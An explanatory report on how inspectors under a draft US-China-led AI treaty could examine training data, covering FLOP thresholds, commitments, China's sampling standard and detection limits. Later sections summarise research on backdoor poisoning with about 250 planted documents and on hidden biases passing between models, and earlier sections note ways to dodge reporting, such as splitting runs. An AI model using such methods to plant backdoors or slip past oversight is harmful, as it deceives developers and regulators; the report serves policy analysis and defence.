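# Inspecting AI training data under a treaty: supervised access, logging, protection against copying, and refusal

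## Training data and what an inspector would look for in it

Training data is everything an AI model learns from: text, images, computer code, human ratings of its answers, text that other models wrote, and practice tasks. In an inspection, someone from outside the company or state that holds the data examines it to find out what a model is likely to learn or whether its developer has followed a rule.

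No international body carries out such inspections, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes them. Under its draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban the largest training runs and monitor mid-sized ones, which would need its approval. A training run is the computation that sets or changes a model's parameters by learning from data. Inspectors could look at the data for a planned run before the coalition approves it.

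### How training works

A language model is a very large formula. Its adjustable numbers are called parameters, and the values that training gives them are called weights, though people use the two words interchangeably. Text enters the formula in pieces called tokens. A token may be a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. In English, a token averages about four characters, or three quarters of a word.

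Training begins with random weights. The model predicts each next token in a passage, and the training program compares each prediction with the actual token and adjusts every weight slightly to make that token more probable. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of tokens and call it pre-training. They use bulk material such as web pages, books, scientific papers and public code, which they filter to remove duplicates and junk. The resulting model can continue almost any text fluently, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

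Post-training uses far less data than pre-training, but each token costs far more. Specialists write good answers for the model to imitate, and raters compare two answers and mark the better one. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution or a broken program with a set of tests. A scoring program grades the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high grades. For reinforcement learning, the data on disk consists of the tasks and the scoring program. Most of the text the model learns from is its own attempts, which it generates during the run, so an inspector who arrives beforehand can read the tasks and the scoring program but not the attempts.

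Developers use model-written data in both stages. A developer may have an existing model rephrase web pages, write exercises or answer thousands of questions, and then train a new model on the output. When the existing model is the stronger of the two, this is called distillation.

### The example run

A rule of thumb connects the size of a model and the amount of its data to the arithmetic that training needs:

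FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the count of arithmetic steps. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out the corrections takes about four more. The rule ignores some smaller items, and for models that use only some of their parameters for each token, it counts only those.

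Training a model with 5 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of data takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP (six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens). That falls between the draft's two thresholds, 10^22 and 10^24, so the run would need approval. It is a small run by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than sixty times as much. Sixty-four of Nvidia's H100 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would finish the example run in about four weeks. At an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip-hour, it would cost a little over $100,000, which a hospital group or a bank could pay as easily as an AI company.

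At 4 bytes a token, the training data takes up about 8 terabytes and fits on a single hard disk. One person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 11,000 years to read it all. An inspector therefore has to search the data, run programs over it or draw samples, though a modest sample will usually miss anything rare.

### What the data can show

The simplest use of an inspection is to check the declared size. Approval depends on total FLOP, which is calculated partly from the number of training tokens, and an inspector with the files can count the tokens in them. That count alone doesn't establish the total FLOP, because a developer may train on the same data more than once. If the developer of the example run trained on its 2 trillion tokens seventeen times, the total would just exceed 10^24 FLOP and the run would be banned, but the files would be identical. The inspector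 therefore also needs the training plan and some way to check later whether the developer followed it.

Reinforcement learning further weakens the link between the size of the training data and the amount of computation. Suppose the developer adds 50,000 mathematics problems of 200 tokens each, a file of about 40 megabytes. If the model makes 64 attempts at each problem, each 10,000 tokens long, and the developer goes through the full set ten times, the model generates 320 billion tokens. Generating them takes about two operations per parameter per token and learning from them takes another six, for a total of roughly 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Training on the 40-megabyte file therefore takes a fifth as much computation as training on the 8 terabytes did.

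An inspector may also look for dangerous material, such as laboratory methods for making a pathogen more transmissible, ways to make nerve agents, or working code for breaking into computers. Failing to find any does not prove that the data contains none, because there is so much data to search and because it takes expert judgement to tell a hazardous protocol from an ordinary virology paper. The owner can help by showing which filters it used and what they removed.

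The draft would restrict research into training algorithms as well as the scale of training, and the form of the data often reveals the training method. Pairs of answers with one marked as better point to learning from human preferences. Tasks bundled with scoring programs point to reinforcement learning, and their subject shows which skill the developer is trying to improve. An inspector would be very interested in tasks that ask a model to speed up the training of other models. Inspectors would also look for distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger model's output. The small model can gain abilities that would otherwise have required far more computation, so a limit on FLOP alone doesn't account for all it gains. Signs of distillation are sometimes obvious, such as an answer that names another company's model as its author, but there is much less to find if the developer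 removes the names and paraphrases the rest.

### What the owner wants to keep back

Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information through verification among the drawbacks of their proposal. Several kinds of information could leak, and these kinds need different protection.

A single leaked personal or health record can harm the person it describes. Removing names helps only partly, since a rare diagnosis with a date and a postcode can identify a patient. A bank has a similar duty to protect its customers' account and payment data, which may also reveal the bank's own positions. A defence ministry that trains a model on classified intelligence reports would normally commit an offence simply by letting a foreign inspector without clearance see one page of them, however closely the visit was supervised.

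Competitors already have much of a developer's raw text, because it comes from the public web, but the mixture is a commercial secret: how much code is used relative to prose, which sources the developer repeats, what it discards, and the order in which the model sees the rest. Learning this is expensive because it requires training many trial models, yet the core of it may fit in a table of a dozen percentages. An inspector could not memorize 8 terabytes of text but could easily memorize that table, and a ban on cameras and memory sticks would not prevent it. Post-training data falls between the raw text and the mixture, since it is small enough to copy in minutes and valuable enough for a rival to train on directly.

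### Hashes and commitments

Hash functions can resolve part of the conflict between checking data and hiding it. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, which serves as the file's fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and the slightest change gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, "hello" produces 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba, and "Hello" produces 64 that begin 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint, and nobody can calculate a file from its fingerprint.

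In a commitment, a developer first gives the inspectors the fingerprint of its dataset and keeps the dataset itself. When it later shows them the data, they compute the fingerprint again and compare. If the developer has changed even a comma in between, the fingerprints will not match.

A competitor can guess a short secret from its fingerprint. Suppose the developer commits to a mixture of 60 per cent web pages, 25 per cent code and 15 per cent books. There are only 5,151 ways to divide a hundred whole percentage points among three sources, so a competitor could compute the fingerprint of each one and see which matches. The usual solution is to attach a long random number to the secret before hashing it, and to reveal that number only when opening the commitment.

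The developer does not have to open all its data to inspection. It can split its 8 terabytes into 8,000 one-gigabyte files and hand over a fingerprint of each. An inspector can then ask for file 4,117 and check it against its fingerprint, learning nothing about the other 7,999 files except that their contents can no longer change without detection. This does not establish that the developer declared all its data or that the training run used the declared data. To show that the run used it, the developer would need a proof of training data, a procedure that convinces a verifier that given data produced given weights.

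### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No treaty gives anyone this access. The draft depends on Washington and Beijing, which have begun to talk about AI, but not about this access. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, chaired by Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Days later, both governments announced a further exchange for November and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets their near-identical announcements side by side. The main visible difference was the term for AI, since the Trump administration prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

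Expectations for the November US-China AI dialogue were modest and did not include training data. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary that drew on people close to the negotiations, expected work on how to grade AI risks, which incidents each side must report and how quickly, and how to bring in more countries. In a speech on 10 November, covered in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent added an exchange of good practice in testing advanced models before release. This was the closest the public agenda came to inspection, but testing a finished model is very different from examining the data used to train it.

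Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told reporters the next day that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no detail on what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them. Bessent described a more definite understanding, that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks contained this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so it rests on Bessent's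 word. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anybody would monitor compliance.

The November dialogue was separate from the summit. UDN reported 27 November as the confirmed date, but it is the only source for that date, and there is no known public account of what the session produced. The two presidents next meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

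Inspection of training data would require far more of both governments than anything they have announced. Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist, and Trump has since said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that the durability of the incident channel, a line for reporting accidents, would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. That protection would matter even more for inspections, because foreign officials would be searching a company's files.

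### Four questions for any inspection

Lawyers, medical researchers, auditors and arms inspectors have all had to examine material that its owner wanted to keep secret, and they face the same practical questions that inspectors of the example run would face. Rules on access must settle who may look at which files, on whose machine, and under whose supervision. Rules on logging must settle what record is kept of each search and whether the inspectors, the owner or both hold it. That record can itself be sensitive, since a list of an inspector's queries shows what the inspector suspects. Rules on copying have to cover notes and memory as well as files. Someone must also decide what follows a refusal. One owner may refuse access because the data includes patients' records, and another because it includes a forbidden dataset. Under the draft, either could lose permission to train.

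## The draft agreement that would let inspectors see training data

Article IV, paragraph 2, of the draft agreement would open training data to inspectors. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, published two versions of the agreement in the autumn of 2025. The September version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and would have staff of a new international agency examine the data. The November version, by Scher and colleagues, would give the final decision to inspectors sent by the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, still describes the November text.

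Neither version is ready to sign. Both describe their numbers as guesses and leave much of the detail to annexes that nobody has written. The September version adds that its writers were not policymakers and did not know international law well.

### Which runs need approval

Both versions ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (the Strict Threshold) and require approval for runs between 10^22 FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs need no permission. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to set limits by what a model can do, but nobody can predict that reliably before training, so they limit the number of arithmetic operations used in training instead. They set the Strict Threshold slightly below the computation used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, to leave a margin for better algorithms. They set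 the Monitored Threshold high enough that a hobbyist would not cross it by accident.

A separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, which in both versions includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many of them have public weights, so Scher and colleagues saw no way to stop people from using them and tried only to limit how much people could change them. This ceiling would apply to the example run if its developer started from an older model. The run would still be legal at 6 × 10^22 FLOP, but training on 3.4 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion would put it over the limit. If the same developer started from random weights, it could train on 33 trillion tokens.

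Approval also depends on someone declaring the run. Under both drafts, every cluster of more than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility, where an undeclared run would be hard to hide, but clusters of 16 or fewer could stay outside. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP. At that rate they would finish the example run in about 44 days, or in about fifteen weeks at the slower chip speed assumed earlier. A developer with roughly $500,000 of hardware could therefore carry out the run without reporting it, and inspectors might hear of it only from a whistleblower. Scher and colleagues accept this weakness near the Monitored Threshold because the same 16 chips would need two years to reach the Strict Threshold.

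### Two versions of paragraph 2

| | September 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight body | International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) | Coalition Technical Body |
| Contents of the report | All training code and estimated FLOP | All training code, all training data and estimated FLOP |
| Access to data | Supervised and logged, with protection against copying | The same |
| Place of review | No rule | The training facility, or secure mechanisms that the oversight body approves |
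| Removal of data | No rule beyond the general protection against copying | Inspectors may not take out data or storage devices |
| Approval | ISIA | A US and a Chinese inspector, both on site and in writing; the oversight body can also deny the run |
| Deadline | 30 days' silence counts as approval, but ISIA can extend the period without limit | None |
| Appeal | Against excessive delay only | None in Article IV |
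| Training methods | No list | Only methods on the Technique Whitelist |
| Information about the run | Stays with ISIA unless it finds a violation; all parties then get enough to judge the matter | Goes to the US and China |
| Executive Council | 15 members, who decide most matters by majority | Initially the US and China, who decide by consensus and can each veto the oversight body |

The sentence on access is nearly identical in the two versions, and both make too little access a ground for denying the run. November's main addition to the report is the training data itself, which creates a contradiction, because a report containing the data would be a copy of it and the draft's next sentence calls for protection against copying. The intended requirement is probably that the data be ready for review, since MIRI gives the example of staff reading it in person at the training facility.

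Worse, read literally, the addition would give the training data to the governments of the United States and China. Article X of the November draft requires the oversight body to pass everything it receives, including reports, to both governments without filtering, and the addition makes the data part of the report. The safeguards in Article IV would not prevent this, because they guard against "unauthorized disclosure" and the agreement itself would authorize this disclosure. Scher and colleagues plainly did not intend this, since their notes list health records, trade secrets, classified material and bank data as things the safeguards should keep from leaking. Negotiators could fix the problem by striking the words "all training data" from the contents of the report, because the agreement's next sentence would still give inspectors access to the data.

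The draft agreement protects models more firmly than data. Under Article XIII of both versions, no party gains access to a model it did not train unless the owner agrees, but no similar rule covers datasets. The developer must still give the oversight body copies of the model, called checkpoints, on request. These copies could expose training data, because language models can memorize passages from it. The model from the example run takes up about 10 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while its training data takes up 8 terabytes, so a memorized patient record could leave the building in a much smaller file than the archive it came from.

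### The example run, from report to pause order

Suppose a Canadian hospital group plans the example run, using public text and its own patients' records. Its 64 chips are already in a monitored facility, because there are more than 16 of them. Canada, as the party to the agreement, must report the run before it starts.

Under the September draft, Canada sends the code and the FLOP estimate to ISIA and lets ISIA's staff examine the data under supervision. If ISIA doesn't respond within 30 days, the hospital may begin training, even if no inspector has looked at the data. ISIA can delay the start by giving notice that it needs more time, and it can do so repeatedly. Canada can complain about an excessive delay to the agency's director or its Executive Council. If the hospital is renting chips that sit idle, each 30 days of waiting costs about $115,000, slightly more than the training itself.

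Under the November draft, the hospital cannot begin until it has both signatures, however long that takes. Staff of the oversight body review the data. An American and a Chinese inspector at the facility then check that the code uses only methods on the Technique Whitelist, the oversight body's list of approved training methods. Scher and colleagues would treat a novel method as evidence that someone had done forbidden research, so an engineer's harmless improvement could lead to an investigation as well as a refusal.

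The draft does not make clear how far the Whitelist would apply to data. Article II includes the selection and generation of data among the methods used to build leading models. If the Whitelist followed that definition, inspectors would need to see the hospital's filters and the mixture of its sources. Under Article IV, however, they would check only the code against the list.

The hospital might avoid some of this through an exemption. Both versions let the oversight body give medical technology, among other uses, a presumption of approval. The September version requires two thirds of the Executive Council to agree, while the November version lets the head of the oversight body grant the presumption, subject to an American or Chinese veto. The November text leaves unclear whether the presumption would bind the two inspectors at the facility, who must still sign.

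Once training has begun, the hospital may make only small changes that the oversight body approved in advance, and it must report each one. The body can monitor the run and order a pause if it sees "worrisome" capabilities or behaviour. A pause lasts until the body considers it safe to continue. When training ends, the body may test the finished model, partly to judge whether the thresholds are still low enough.

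Under the November draft, the United States and China can each veto the oversight body's decisions, which on a plain reading include pause orders. Either country could then lift a pause on a training run by one of its own companies, but Canada could do nothing for the hospital.

### What the wording leaves open

The oversight body alone decides whether access is "sufficient". It could accept a random sample from a hospital and demand every file from an AI company, and neither could know beforehand how much access would be enough. If the body had to publish its criteria, it would be harder to accuse of favouritism.

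The drafts do not specify who decides what logging is "appropriate to the data's sensitivity", who writes the log, who keeps it, or whether a Canadian official or a hospital employee supervises the access. The sensitivity of patients' records is a reason to record every search, but a log of the search terms and the passages found would itself contain medical information. If the oversight body kept that log, it would again go to Washington and Beijing under Article X of the November draft.

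Some vagueness is normal at this stage. Both papers point out that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspection to separate agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. But the draft agreement promises an annex only for monitoring a training run in progress, and none for access to data. MIRI expects the American and Chinese governments to test verification methods together before they agree on binding limits. Running such trials on data that neither side minds showing would be a sensible way to find out how much access is enough.

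A denial is harder to challenge than a delay. Neither version provides an appeal against a denial, so Canada would have to use the general dispute procedure in Article XI. Under the September draft, it could seek a majority on a fifteen-member council, where the United States and China would have one vote each. Under the November draft, those two countries initially make up the whole council and must agree, so the government whose inspector refused to sign could block the complaint. The procedure also suits disputes between states better than complaints against the oversight body, since its deadlines apply to a party that has to answer for its own conduct.

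A developer must also report all training data before the run starts, but in reinforcement learning most of the data consists of the model's own attempts, which do not exist yet. Both drafts define a training run to include reinforcement learning, but they provide only indirect checks on this data. Inspectors can read the code that will generate the attempts and ask for checkpoints during the run, and Article VII lets the oversight body arrange for declared work to be rerun to see whether it matches. A better rule would ask for the generating procedure in advance and a running record of what it produced.

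Suppose the developer in the earlier example already has the 5-billion-parameter model and carries out only the reinforcement learning on 50,000 mathematics problems. Whether this run crosses the Monitored Threshold depends on what counts as training. Learning from the model's attempts at the problems takes 9.6 × 10^21 FLOP, which is just under the threshold. Generating the attempts takes another 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP, and the total of 1.28 × 10^22 is over it. Both drafts define a training run as a process that optimizes a model's parameters, and it is arguable whether generating the attempts is part of that process. If it isn't, the run stays under the threshold and the developer doesn't have to disclose anything.

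Article IV also has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A developer could divide the example run into seven parts, each below 10^22 FLOP, and claim that none of them needed a report. An oversight body would presumably treat the parts as a single run, but it would have to argue this without a provision to cite.

### Inspectors from rival states

Scher and colleagues changed who would do the inspecting because they expected the United States and China each to insist on verification based on its own analysis. They wanted to build on the large intelligence services both countries already have rather than create an international equivalent. They also wanted a council small enough to change the rules quickly when the technology changed. They think no agreement is viable without both countries, and that any other state with real power would join only if it suited its interests.

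The draft agreement would also let inspectors see training data because the data can show whether someone is training a model for a dangerous task, such as automating AI research. Regular inspection of mid-sized runs would show whether algorithms were still improving despite the restrictions on research. If they were, the thresholds would have to come down.

The change makes cheating harder and secrets less safe. An American official who has seen a Chinese dataset does not have to trust an agency's account of it. But officials expert enough to judge a dataset could also make the best use of what they learn, and in the November version they work for governments whose companies compete with the developer. In a note on chip monitoring, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that parties will want to protect military secrets and user data, and say the methods should be secure and, where possible, narrow.

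Article VII of the draft agreement allows foreign inspectors less physical access at sensitive sites when they verify how chips are used. Article IV still requires an American and a Chinese inspector at the facility before any training run above 10^22 FLOP. The draft does not specify which article prevails, which a defence ministry with classified training data would want to know.

The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other under the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned intermediate-range missiles, and the START I treaty of 1991, which cut long-range nuclear weapons. The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which serve agreements with nearly worldwide membership, use international staff instead. The November draft applies the two-power method to the whole world, which makes the American-Soviet treaties a weaker precedent for it. American and Soviet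 inspectors had something to lose if they abused their position, because the other side was inspecting their country in return, whereas Canada would have no inspectors in American or Chinese facilities.

The Cold War inspections were also far less intrusive in some places than reading a company's files. Scher and colleagues note that at the missile plants under continuous watch, inspectors could weigh the vehicles that left and sometimes x-ray them, but could not enter the vehicles or the plants.

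The November text would not prevent an inspecting state from withholding approval to gain an advantage. Its inspector does not have to give a reason, meet a deadline or find fault with the data or code. The inspector may also demand changes, which could slow a rival's training run or make its model worse without refusing approval. The inspected party has a say in who carries out short-notice inspections of suspected sites, but Article IV gives it no such right.

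Fear of retaliation would discourage the two powers from blocking each other's training runs, at least while both had about the same number waiting. A country with few runs planned would lose less from a standstill than a country with many. Every other country would depend on the goodwill of both powers. Scher and colleagues could fairly reply that neither power would join without a veto. But a deadline and a duty to give written reasons would make the veto much harder to abuse, without reducing the data inspectors could see.

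### If a party trains anyway

If the hospital fails to get approval but starts the run anyway, Canada must halt and report the run once it finds out. If Canada does nothing, the chips are the easiest point of control because they are in a monitored facility. Under both drafts, operators must switch off hardware whose use the oversight body cannot verify. The November draft also provides for chips that the Executive Council could disable remotely, though the technology to do this securely was not ready when Scher and colleagues wrote.

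Any other party can also open a dispute. Canada would then have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues took this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention but halved its ten-day deadline for an explanation because software moves quickly. If the other party is not satisfied, it can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Once the Executive Council approves the request, Canada must open the site within 24 hours. Since the example run takes about four weeks, inspectors could plausibly arrive before it ended if the council acted quickly.

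A council that finds a violation can order closer monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the drafts call Protective Actions. The September draft allowed a majority of the fifteen members to do this, but the November draft requires consensus, so the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. A possible defense of the change is that a hostile majority could not have coerced either country anyway.

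Under Article XII, any party may take Protective Actions without the council's permission if there is credible evidence that someone is trying to develop superintelligence in breach of the agreement. These actions include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, the state should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The state must explain its actions publicly, and the council reviews them afterwards.

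Article II of both versions presumes that unauthorized AI development is aimed at superintelligence if it breaks the limits in Article IV. If "limits" means only the FLOP ceilings, a hospital training a 5-billion-parameter medical model is safe from the presumption, because its run is far below them. If the word also covers the approval requirement, the hospital's model would count as an attempt to build superintelligence because an inspector had not approved it. No reasonable government would consider a strike on the hospital's computers proportionate, but the wording makes it easier to move toward one than can have been intended. Confining the presumption to runs above the ceilings would fix this.

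Leaving the agreement would not help Canada much. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, either move its large chip clusters to a place the coalition controls or make them permanently unusable. After it left, other states could still take Protective Actions against it if they had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence.

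## China's sampling test for training data

The draft agreement sets no minimum for how much data inspectors must see, but China has set one for companies that offer generative AI to its public. People must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and software must check at least a tenth of all the training data. Both figures first appeared in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), by TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardization, says the document supports the security assessment in Article 17 of China's interim rules on generative AI. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, kept both figures and took effect on 1 November 2025.

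### Who tests, and what counts as a failure

Companies test their own data or hire a third party to do it. The main checks in the 2025 standard are these:

| Check | Minimum sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Content, by hand | 4,000 items of each type of data (text, images, audio, video) | 96% of items acceptable |
| Content, by keyword search and classification software | 10% of each type of data | 98% of items acceptable |
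| Personal information | 4,000 items from all training data | Consent or another legal basis for every item that contains any |
| Each source, before and after collection | No fixed number | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |

The 2024 document had the same pass rates for content but took both samples from the training data as a whole.

An item fails the content checks if it contains any of 31 listed risks. Eight are broadly political or criminal, such as inciting separatism, promoting terrorism or spreading harmful falsehoods. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven are harms to individuals, such as breaches of privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unreliable content in sensitive services such as medicine. The list has no entry for weapons recipes or for tasks that teach a model to do AI research, although a clause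 on content banned by law would cover some weapons recipes. TC260 separately told companies to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help to make biological weapons, but did not make these part of the sampling test, so an oversight body would need its own list.

Under the 2024 document, a company sends the regulator a report when it files its service for approval. The report gives a result and supporting evidence for each requirement. If the company did the testing itself, at least three people take responsibility for the report by signing it: the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person in charge of the legal part. The company does not have to hand over the training data, so an official may learn that 3,900 of 4,000 items passed but never read any of them. A company that does its own testing also draws the sample and grades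 it.

The 2025 standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation puts the sampling figures in an appendix marked "for reference". Its main text requires companies to filter all training data before use. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek helped to draft the standard, so large developers can presumably meet the figures. Translators at Georgetown University, in an introduction to their English version, doubted how far anyone could enforce its stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete.

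### What 4,000 documents can reveal

If a share *p* of the documents is bad, a randomly chosen document is acceptable with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such documents are all acceptable with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. So the chance of finding at least one bad document is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose the 2 trillion tokens of the example run come as 2 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each. A reader would need about 200 hours to get through 4,000 of them, which is five working weeks. The chance of finding something depends heavily on how much there is to find:

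| Bad documents among 2 billion | Share of the data | Chance that 4,000 documents include at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 0.1% | 98% |
| 200,000 | 0.01% | 33% |
| 50,000 | 0.0025% | 10% |
| 250 | 0.0000125% | 0.05% |

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of 250 bad documents among the 2 billion, inspectors would have to read about 24 million, which would take one person 137 years without a break. If all 4,000 documents in a sample were acceptable, they could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 1.5 million of the total were bad.

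The Chinese hand check allows up to 160 unacceptable items in a sample of 4,000. A dataset in which 3 per cent of documents were bad would almost always pass, and in the example run that would be 60 million documents. This tolerance suits a regulator that wants to keep the general level of objectionable text low, but not an inspector looking for nerve agent recipes, who would want to act on a single discovery. The check for personal information is closer to what a treaty needs, because the dataset fails if even one item lacks a legal basis.

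The formula also assumes that the sample is random and that readers recognize any bad content in it. Inspectors could ensure the sample is random by collecting fingerprints of all the files before choosing which documents to open. Ensuring that readers recognize bad content is harder, and two lines of experiments show why recognition matters.

### How a few documents can change a model

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many planted documents it takes to give a model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on ordinary text mixed with 100, 250 or 500 planted documents. A model with the backdoor produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally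 otherwise. The researchers trained 72 models, three for each combination of settings, to check that the results did not depend on chance.

The backdoor failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models much harder to attack. The absolute number of planted examples also mattered most when Souly and colleagues trained existing models further, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

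The example run's 5 billion parameters fall within the range Souly and colleagues tested, but its 2 trillion tokens are nearly eight times their largest dataset, so applying the figure of 250 documents to this run is an extrapolation. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to learn, and a more complicated one may need more documents. They did not test whether a backdoor survives realistic post-training. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

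Later work gives some reason to think that post-training weakens the effect of planted text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes models that learned from such text to favour one named entity over another. After instruction training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the effect, and one with 1.3 billion kept less than 15 per cent. Both are smaller than the model in the example run, and a preference is different from a backdoor. I would not treat 250 as a fixed danger level, but it is low enough that a clean sample of 4,000 cannot rule out deliberate tampering.

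### Data that looks harmless

A person who reads every document can still miss an influence that no single document shows. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported such an effect, which they called subliminal learning. A teacher model with a preference for an animal produced sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained more than numbers and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and reproduces the effect.

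Nief and colleagues found the effect in two families of openly available models but not in a third. It appeared when they used LoRA, which saves computation by training a small addition to a model and leaving the original weights unchanged, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. One student model mentioned wolves in about 9 per cent of its answers before training and 50 per cent afterwards, but in only 13 per cent once the researchers removed a standard instruction that had accompanied the training data. A developer that trains every weight from a random start, as in the example run, is therefore less exposed to this effect than one that adapts an existing model with a method such as LoRA.

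Other researchers have since reproduced the effect in new settings. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends it to models that process images, where it grew stronger with more data from the teacher model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), student models picked up preferences from data that showed little or no trace of them to a human reader or an AI judge.

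*Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) discusses a version that is more worrying for inspectors. Andrew Draganov and colleagues used ordinary written answers instead of numbers and removed every explicit mention of the bias, but it still passed between models from different companies. None of the defences they tried on the data found the bias reliably, even when the defender knew what to look for.

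### Searching the whole dataset by machine

A program can examine all 2 billion documents, so its findings don't depend on which ones happen to be sampled. Reading 8 terabytes from one disk at 250 megabytes a second takes about nine hours. In that time a program could count the tokens, search for exact phrases and list every document that names another company's model. Grading text by its content needs more computation, but a classifier with 100 million parameters would use only about 4 × 10^20 FLOP on the whole dataset. That is less than 1 per cent of the computation for training, and the developer's 64 chips could finish in under five hours.

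A classifier that wrongly flagged just one acceptable document in a thousand would produce 2 million false alarms in the example run, alongside at most 250 planted documents. Checking every flagged document would take one person more than eleven years of continuous reading. Software is therefore much better at finding something specific, such as a known document or a distinctive phrase, than at finding anything that might be dangerous.

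China's 10 per cent machine sample has the same weakness. In the example run, it would cover 200 million documents and include about 25 of the 250 planted ones. If the software recognized only one in a hundred planted documents, it would have a 22 per cent chance of flagging at least one.

A program can also measure patterns that exist only across the whole dataset. Jürß and Liò did this for the hidden biases that Draganov's team had studied. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted the average embedding of answers that unbiased models gave to the same question. They then averaged the differences over the whole dataset, which can reveal a bias too slight to see in a single answer when there are thousands of them. Finally, they looked for the 20 terms in a large vocabulary that were closest to that average.

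When the data could be compared with answers from a clean copy of the teacher, the 20 terms included one related to the true bias in 97 per cent of cases, with false alarms in 7 per cent of comparisons. Without knowledge of the teacher, the method found 57 per cent of the biases, with false alarms in 11 per cent of comparisons. It often identified only a general category, such as religion when the bias was towards Catholicism, and it could not distinguish praise from criticism.

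These were also easy conditions, because every answer in each dataset came from a biased teacher and each dataset had a single bias. If only 250 documents among 2 billion were biased, the average would barely change. The method suits post-training data written by another model. For such data, inspectors should ask which model wrote it and whether they can query a clean copy. Judging by these results, that information would help them more than many extra weeks of reading.

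### Which treaty questions the data can answer

Besides counting tokens, inspectors with access to the files can use a modest sample to learn what kinds of material the developer uses. If a quarter of the documents are computer code, a random sample of 4,000 documents will usually give an estimate within 1.3 percentage points of the true share. That is accurate enough to reveal the mixture, which the developer wants to keep secret.

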